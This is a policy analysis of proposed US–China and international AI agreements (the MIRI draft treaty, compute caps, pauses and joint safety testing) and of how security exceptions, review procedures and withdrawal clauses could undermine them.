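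Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that neither government put this in a written statement after the talks. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called for AI to remain under human control but doesn't mention military decisions.

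Bessent's two formulations also differ. If humans must take part in "any" military decision, a drone could not choose even one target alone. It could if the limit covers only "major" actions, and each side would decide what counted as major. The word could work like a self-judging exception in an unwritten agreement. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). In November 2024, by contrast, Washington and Beijing both published the understanding between Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise had no verification either, but both governments had acknowledged the same wording.

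Trump also told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails" and that both wanted "moderate regulations", according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. But at the same summit he rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reports. The two positions are compatible if he meant rules that each country writes for itself, possibly after talking to the other. Such rules would need no common procedure, and each government could change its own at will.

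The next round of the dialogue was set for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. The specialists who spoke to VOA had modest hopes for the talks. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the most realistic aim was for each country to explain how it saw the risks and what it could do about them at home. A shared definition of a serious incident would be a larger step. Outsiders could then compare incidents that later became public with the warnings the two governments had sent, if the governments disclosed those warnings.

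## Exceptions in proposed compute limits, pauses and joint testing

The United States and China have not yet announced any understanding on AI that limits how powerful a model may become. Some researchers want governments to go much further. The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen draft articles with a commentary on each. Scher and colleagues offer the text as an illustration for governments to rewrite, and they accept that the political will for it doesn't exist yet.

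The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, roughly four times the upper limit.

### Inspection by consensus, force without a vote

An Executive Council governs the agreement under Article III. Its first members, the United States and China, must agree on every proactive decision. Article X lets any party request a challenge inspection of a suspected site, but the Council must approve it by consensus, so the United States or China can block an inspection on its own territory. If it consents, it must give access within 24 hours, but it can still reject individual inspectors.

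Scher and colleagues modelled this article on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reversed its voting rule. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it.

Article XII contains the draft's most important unilateral exception. If a party has credible evidence that anyone is developing superintelligence in breach of the limits, or is about to, it may take "Protective Actions" against them without a prior vote. These include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and destroying data centres by military force. The Council reviews the action afterwards and can respond if it finds the action unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted. Such a finding would presumably need consensus too, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

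If the United States suspected that China had a secret data centre, it would need China's vote to send inspectors, but it could attack based on its own reading of the evidence. It wouldn't need evidence that China wants superintelligence, because Article II presumes this aim whenever someone exceeds the limits without authorisation. Except in emergencies, a state should try other measures before attacking, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The list of measures is open-ended, but it doesn't mention a challenge inspection.

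Attacking is easier only in law, since China could retaliate with nuclear weapons. In practice, the clause would probably matter more for cyberattacks and for data centres in countries that can't retaliate. If China refused to approve an inspection in a smaller country, the United States could still claim a right to attack the site. The other parties also promise not to retaliate against an action that meets the article's conditions. This removes much of the penalty that discourages governments from using an escape clause in Rosendorff and Milner's model. If the Council can't agree whether the conditions were met, the attacked state will judge for itself, and it will probably decide that they weren't. These are inferences from reading the articles together.

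Scher and colleagues include the clause because they believe that one superintelligence anywhere would threaten everyone, so a deadlocked council could be fatal. They also argue that a violator is easier to deter if it knows what to expect. Since no agreement can stop a state from defending itself, they prefer to write the power down and limit it. The action must be a last resort, and the state may not use it to take territory or change a government. The state must also publish a statement that identifies its target and the conditions for stopping, although it can delay this for as long as security requires.

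The accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. These deadlines are short in the hope that other states will wait for a ruling. Inspectors monitor declared sites continuously without needing a new vote, so the veto matters mainly for undeclared sites.

The main danger is that a member attacks because of an honest mistake. As with the unilateralist's curse, the most alarmed member would decide for everyone, and an inspection is one of the best ways to correct its error. The draft should therefore make inspecting easier than attacking. Copying the chemical weapons rule wouldn't be enough, because if one of the Council's two members accused the other, neither could vote and nobody could decide. Negotiators could enlarge the Council or make inspections automatic on request. The draft already limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each country,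 so automatic ones wouldn't become harassment. Negotiators could also require a state to request an inspection before it attacks, unless it can show that it has no time.

### Exempting 5 per cent of the chips

To enforce the compute cap, the draft requires any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, to be in a declared, monitored facility. Article VII allows lighter checks at sites sensitive for national security, with less physical access for foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues expect this to make the agreement more acceptable to armies and intelligence agencies, but concede that other parties may find it unfair. They still want someone to verify what the chips are doing, and chips that nobody can verify must stay off.

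A government might ask for a full exemption instead. Suppose it has declared 100,000 H100-class chips and a security clause exempts 5 per cent of them from inspection. The limit of 10²⁴ FLOP still applies to those 5,000 chips, but nobody can check whether the government respects it. If each chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly 40 per cent of an H100's rated speed, together they perform 2 × 10¹⁸ a second and reach the limit in just under six days. In a year they could perform 63 times as many operations as the limit allows for one training run, or about 16 times what DeepSeek-R1 needed.

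| Exempt chips | Share of the 100,000 | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5% | 6 days |
| 500 | 0.5% | 58 days |
| 79 | 0.08% | 1 year |
| 16 | 0.016% | 5 years |

Even these times may be overestimates. Scher and colleagues assume less precise arithmetic and better use of each chip, which would let 5,000 chips reach the limit in just over two days. They also cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. If secret research kept up that pace, an exemption for 79 chips would have to shrink to about 9 after two years to remain equally safe.

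An exemption that sounds small as a percentage can therefore defeat the cap. Exempting a fixed number of chips, like the 20-tonne limit on emergency use of methyl bromide, would be much safer, but the number would have to be tiny. Later review would come too late, because if a council met 30 days after a government invoked the clause, the 5,000 chips could already have completed five runs at the limit, and copies of the resulting models could be anywhere.

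The draft lets the technical body that administers the agreement limit the speed of connections between chips, which is another way to protect military secrets. Training usually needs much faster connections than running a finished model does, so an army under this limit could run existing models while inspectors checked the cables and not its data. This looks better than an exemption, but it would fail if someone found a way to train over slow connections, so the draft restricts research on distributed training.

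Some designs try to leave no room for exceptions. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a "Compute Pause Button" that would include tamper-proof limits inside the chips. A government that wanted to exceed the limit would have to defeat the hardware as well as break the agreement. But the paper acknowledges that some of these mechanisms aren't ready. If negotiators later added a security exception, they would also need a way to unlock some chips, and whoever controlled the unlocking would control when the exception could be used.

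### A joint laboratory above the limit

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes several proposals that would let a shared laboratory exceed the limit that binds everyone else. Under Tolga Bilge's, only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory could train models above 10²³ FLOP, and nobody could go above 2.5 × 10²⁵. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would reserve everything above 10²⁴ FLOP for a Multinational AGI Consortium (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches humans across all cognitive tasks). Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues would use levels of risk instead of FLOP. Their joint laboratory could work above a "tolerable" level, and development above an "unacceptable" level would stop until adequate safeguards existed.

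The case for such a laboratory is that many developers say they would like to slow down but fear that rivals would overtake them. Finke argues that a single project could better balance progress and safety research, and that its members could restrict it as needed. The drawbacks are also large. Governments would have to cooperate to a perhaps unprecedented degree, and a successful laboratory could become powerful compared with any one member. If the limits could end only once a particular state had joined the laboratory, that state could keep them in force by staying out.

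Scher and colleagues want to halt development first because they think nobody knows how to make very advanced AI share human values, and that an international body would know no more than a company. Yet they list a cautious, globally monitored project among the possible conditions for lifting the ban. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether a shared project may start before the safety problems are solved.

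The laboratory's members would decide together what it trains, so it isn't a unilateral exception. It might give their council more influence in practice, since the most valuable research would need the council's consent. But it would make withdrawal more dangerous, because a departing member would leave with scientists who had already built larger models, and perhaps with copies of the models. A state that leaves a ban covering everyone must work out for itself how to build them. This is all inference, since none of it has been tried.

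### How much notice a pause needs

Like most arms treaties, the MIRI draft lets a party withdraw if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests (Article XV), but it requires 12 months' notice. During that year the departing state must hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, or disable them permanently. Other states may still take Protective Actions against it afterwards. The clause is therefore much less reassuring to a doubtful legislature than an ordinary exit clause, because leaving the agreement does not in practice free a state from the ban.

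Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal from an agreement between NATO's members and China. The main concern is that a state that never signed could get enough chips to train at the limit. The signatories would need to be free to respond before that state finished its data centre, and the fastest frontier data centre to date took about four months to build. If no outside state could develop frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause. The agreement would also come up for renewal after five years, which would let a government leave without an emergency.

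The twelve-month notice period gives the remaining parties time to make a departing state harmless, while the four-month period is meant to keep signatories from being bound by the pause for too long as an outsider catches up. Whether either period is adequate depends on how fast a country could advance once it stopped pausing.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. Both stop improving their models but keep installing chips, so their computing power doubles every six months. If the follower secretly resumed work at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up with the halted leader. This is longer than its six-month lag because most of its earlier progress came from copying the leader, and the closer it gets, the less there is left to copy. If it resumed after a year, catching up would take 8.61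 months, and after two years 5.74, because it would have more chips.

Monitoring catches a cheat at random, at an average rate of *m* findings a month. If the other country has *w* months to respond, the chance of a finding in time is 1 − e^(−mw). Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the pause, 3.2 if it cheats and the other doesn't respond in time, and 1 if both race. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

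(1 − e^(−mw)) × 1 + e^(−mw) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5.

This requires *mw* to be at least 0.383, which means a 32 per cent chance of catching the cheat in time. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*, and the pause is worth only 1.5 more to it than a race, so each will accept monitoring that yields at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056, findings a month. At that rate, *mw* reaches 0.383 only if the response time is at least about 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time drops below this after 18.9 months, and the two countries would then no longer agree to the pause.

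These dates are illustrations, as Gan says. The values that the countries place on survival and on controlling AI are not based on evidence, and the risks and costs are also assumptions. If monitoring cost half as much, the pause would last until month 31.8, and if it cost twice as much, the pause could never start. A two-month delay in restarting research would make the pause end earlier, at month 10.9.

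Gan also ran the model with the much higher risks from the scenario it is based on, in which a race has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. The pause then works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a leader that caught the follower cheating would rather stay paused than join such a dangerous race, so its threat to respond isn't credible.

Gan's 6.89-month window does not show that Finke's four-month notice period is too short or that MIRI's twelve-month period is long enough, because the window starts when a secret advance begins, whereas notice comes before a lawful departure. If a follower gives notice two years into the pause and waits for it to expire, even a four-month period gives the leader those four months and roughly another five before the follower catches up.

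If the follower starts training on the day it gives notice, it catches up with the leader after 5.74 months. Under Finke's rule, a leader that gave notice the same day would no longer be bound after four months, less than two months before the follower caught up. Under a 12-month rule, it would still be bound for about six months after losing its lead, unless the follower's breach released it. The longer notice period is therefore safer only if inspectors stay and the departing state has to disable its chips early in that period. MIRI's draft requires the state to disable them within the 12 months but sets no earlier deadline.

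### An open advance that claims to be lawful

Gan's model covers only secret advances. A government that used a security exception might announce that it was resuming some research and cite the relevant article. The other country would then learn this without paying for monitoring, so the limit of 6.89 months would no longer apply. The other country would only need to restart before the first caught up. Two years into the pause, that would mean within 5.74 months.

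The open advance could still succeed if its legal justification made the other country hesitate. Under Gan's payoffs, a country gains from an announced advance if the chance of a timely response is below 32 per cent, the same threshold as before. That chance now depends on the other country's willingness to respond instead of its ability to detect the advance. A country that would certainly respond to a secret breach might hold back if allies, courts or its own voters thought the exception applied. This argument extends Gan's model and isn't one of the paper's results.

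Reviewing an exception after a country invokes it could make things worse if the other parties had to keep pausing until the review ended. If the review takes six months and restarting takes two, the others can respond after 8 months. Following a one-year pause, that is just soon enough, because the first country needs 8.61 months to catch up. Following a two-year pause, the first country would already have pulled ahead by month 8. The agreement could avoid this by releasing the other parties as soon as a country invokes the exception, or by letting them do the same amount of exempted research as that country. Matching would increase the overall danger but reduce the strategic gain from going first.

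Limiting the exemption to a small share of a country's chips would help less than it might seem. In Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of the computation devoted to it, so a country that used 5 per cent of its usual research computation would still do its own research at about 22 per cent of the usual speed.

The problem would be greater in a long pause, such as Plan A, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project has proposed. According to Gan, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Each country would declare its computing power, and inspectors would count chips and audit data centres. Training would take place only in audited clusters, and research would be transparent. A security exemption for some data centres would weaken all of these checks.

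At the growth rate Gan assumes, computing power would double ten times during the five years, to about a thousand times its initial level. Gan's figure of 18.9 months doesn't apply directly to Plan A, because Gan's example stops development at an earlier stage. But Plan A would probably need cheap monitoring, limits on new chips or both. The MIRI draft lets the Council cap annual chip production, which would make the response time shrink more slowly. An exception for military chip factories would undo this even if nobody used the new chips during the pause.

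### Withheld models and test results

Existing testing arrangements give governments little power over developers. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield and colleagues propose, would give them more. Above a compute threshold, auditors would examine a developer's models, information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could order a pause in development if the risks were unacceptable. A government that accepted these rules for its companies might still want the right to withhold classified models or results.

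A right to withhold models from joint testing would distort the evidence, because the abilities that testers worry about, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, are the ones a government is most likely to classify. Suppose a country has 20 models above the threshold, four of them dangerous, and withholds three of the dangerous ones and one of the others. The institutes then see 16 models, one of them dangerous, and estimate the share of dangerous models at 6 per cent instead of 20, an error that testing the 16 more carefully wouldn't correct.

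Reporting the number of withheld models would help a good deal. If the institutes know that four of the 20 models are missing, they can work out that between one and five of the 20 are dangerous, or 5 to 25 per cent. The range is wide, but it includes the true share, and a growing number of withheld models would be a warning. A government can report the number without revealing what the models do.

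Under Article XIII of the MIRI draft, the technical body uses test results to decide whether the FLOP limits need to change. If a government withheld from testing a model that was unusually capable for its size, the body might leave the limits too high for every country.

A government could also exploit the weaknesses of the tests. Scholefield and colleagues report that small changes to a prompt can significantly alter the results, and that Britain's institute says evaluations can't currently certify a system as safe. They also cite Luca Righetti's argument that a model that passes a test for a dangerous ability isn't necessarily dangerous, although one that fails is probably safe in that respect. For example, a model may answer biology questions well without being able to help a beginner make a weapon. A government could therefore dispute almost any order to pause, especially if it alone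 had seen the full results.

The burden of proof may matter more than the wording of the security exception. Miotti and Wasil want developers to provide positive evidence that their models are safe. Under that rule, withholding a result would leave the developer without permission to continue. If the institutes instead had to prove that a model was dangerous, withholding the same result would protect the developer.

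An agreement can also protect secrets without exempting a model from testing. Under the MIRI draft, officials of the technical body test the models. Other governments may receive only a summary, and they get access to a model they didn't train only if its owner agrees. For training runs that need approval, the officials examine code and data under supervision and can refuse the run if they don't see enough. A military might still reject this for fear of leaks, but it would then be objecting to how well the officials protect secrets rather than to testing itself.

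### Four designs compared

The following table compares a self-judged exception, later review, prior approval and no exception. "Response" means how soon the other parties could react to a dangerous model or training run. A dagger marks entries that closely follow a claim or provision in one of the proposals. The rest are inferences from the examples above and from older treaties.

| Agreement and design | Chance that states join | Response | Risk of abuse |
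|---|---|---|---|
| **Compute cap:** self-judged | High for armed forces, lower for states that distrust them | Probably too late | Very high |
| Later review | Fairly high | After the run | High |
| Prior approval | Moderate | Before the run† | Fairly low, unless members trade favours |
| No exception | Low without protection for military secrets† | During the run, at declared sites† | Low, apart from hidden chips |
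| **Pause:** self-judged | Uncertain, because rivals could use it too | Fast if others may restart at once | Very high |
| Later review | Moderate | Slow if others must wait for a ruling | High |
| Prior approval | Moderate | Before research resumes | Fairly low |
| No exception | Low if states cannot withdraw either† | Fast after an open breach | Low, apart from secret advances |
| **Joint testing:** self-judged | High | Perhaps never | High and hard to detect |
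| Later review | Fairly high | Possibly after release | Moderate |
| Prior approval | Moderate | Before release, but slower | Fairly low |
| No exception | Low for military models | Before further development or release† | Low, apart from leaks |

The column on joining is the least certain, because a broad exception makes a government's own promise easier to accept but makes the other governments' promises less useful to it. In a pause, which is close to a weakest-link agreement, the second effect could easily be larger. A country that joins mainly to restrain its rival has little reason to sign a text that lets the rival resume whenever the rival thinks its security requires it.

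For a compute cap, prior approval with a fixed, very small quantity seems the best of the four options. The MIRI draft already has a similar rule for civilian uses. Its technical body can authorise larger runs for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars, and either Council member can veto the permission. Most legitimate needs are predictable, so waiting for approval would do little harm. A vague purpose such as "safety research" would still be risky, as it was with Japan's whaling permits, so the body would have to limit each permit to a particular training run.

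A pause probably works better with a usable right to withdraw and no exceptions. An exception lets a country continue the paused work while it remains a member and its partners stay bound. If it withdraws instead, its partners can withdraw too. This makes a pause fragile, but each country can see when it has ended.

Joint testing can allow more flexibility, because the institutes can still learn from the other results when one is withheld. A government could keep results secret for a limited time if it reported that it had done so and let a few cleared testers from other countries see them. It should have much less freedom to withhold a model from testing entirely, because there would then be no results to review later.
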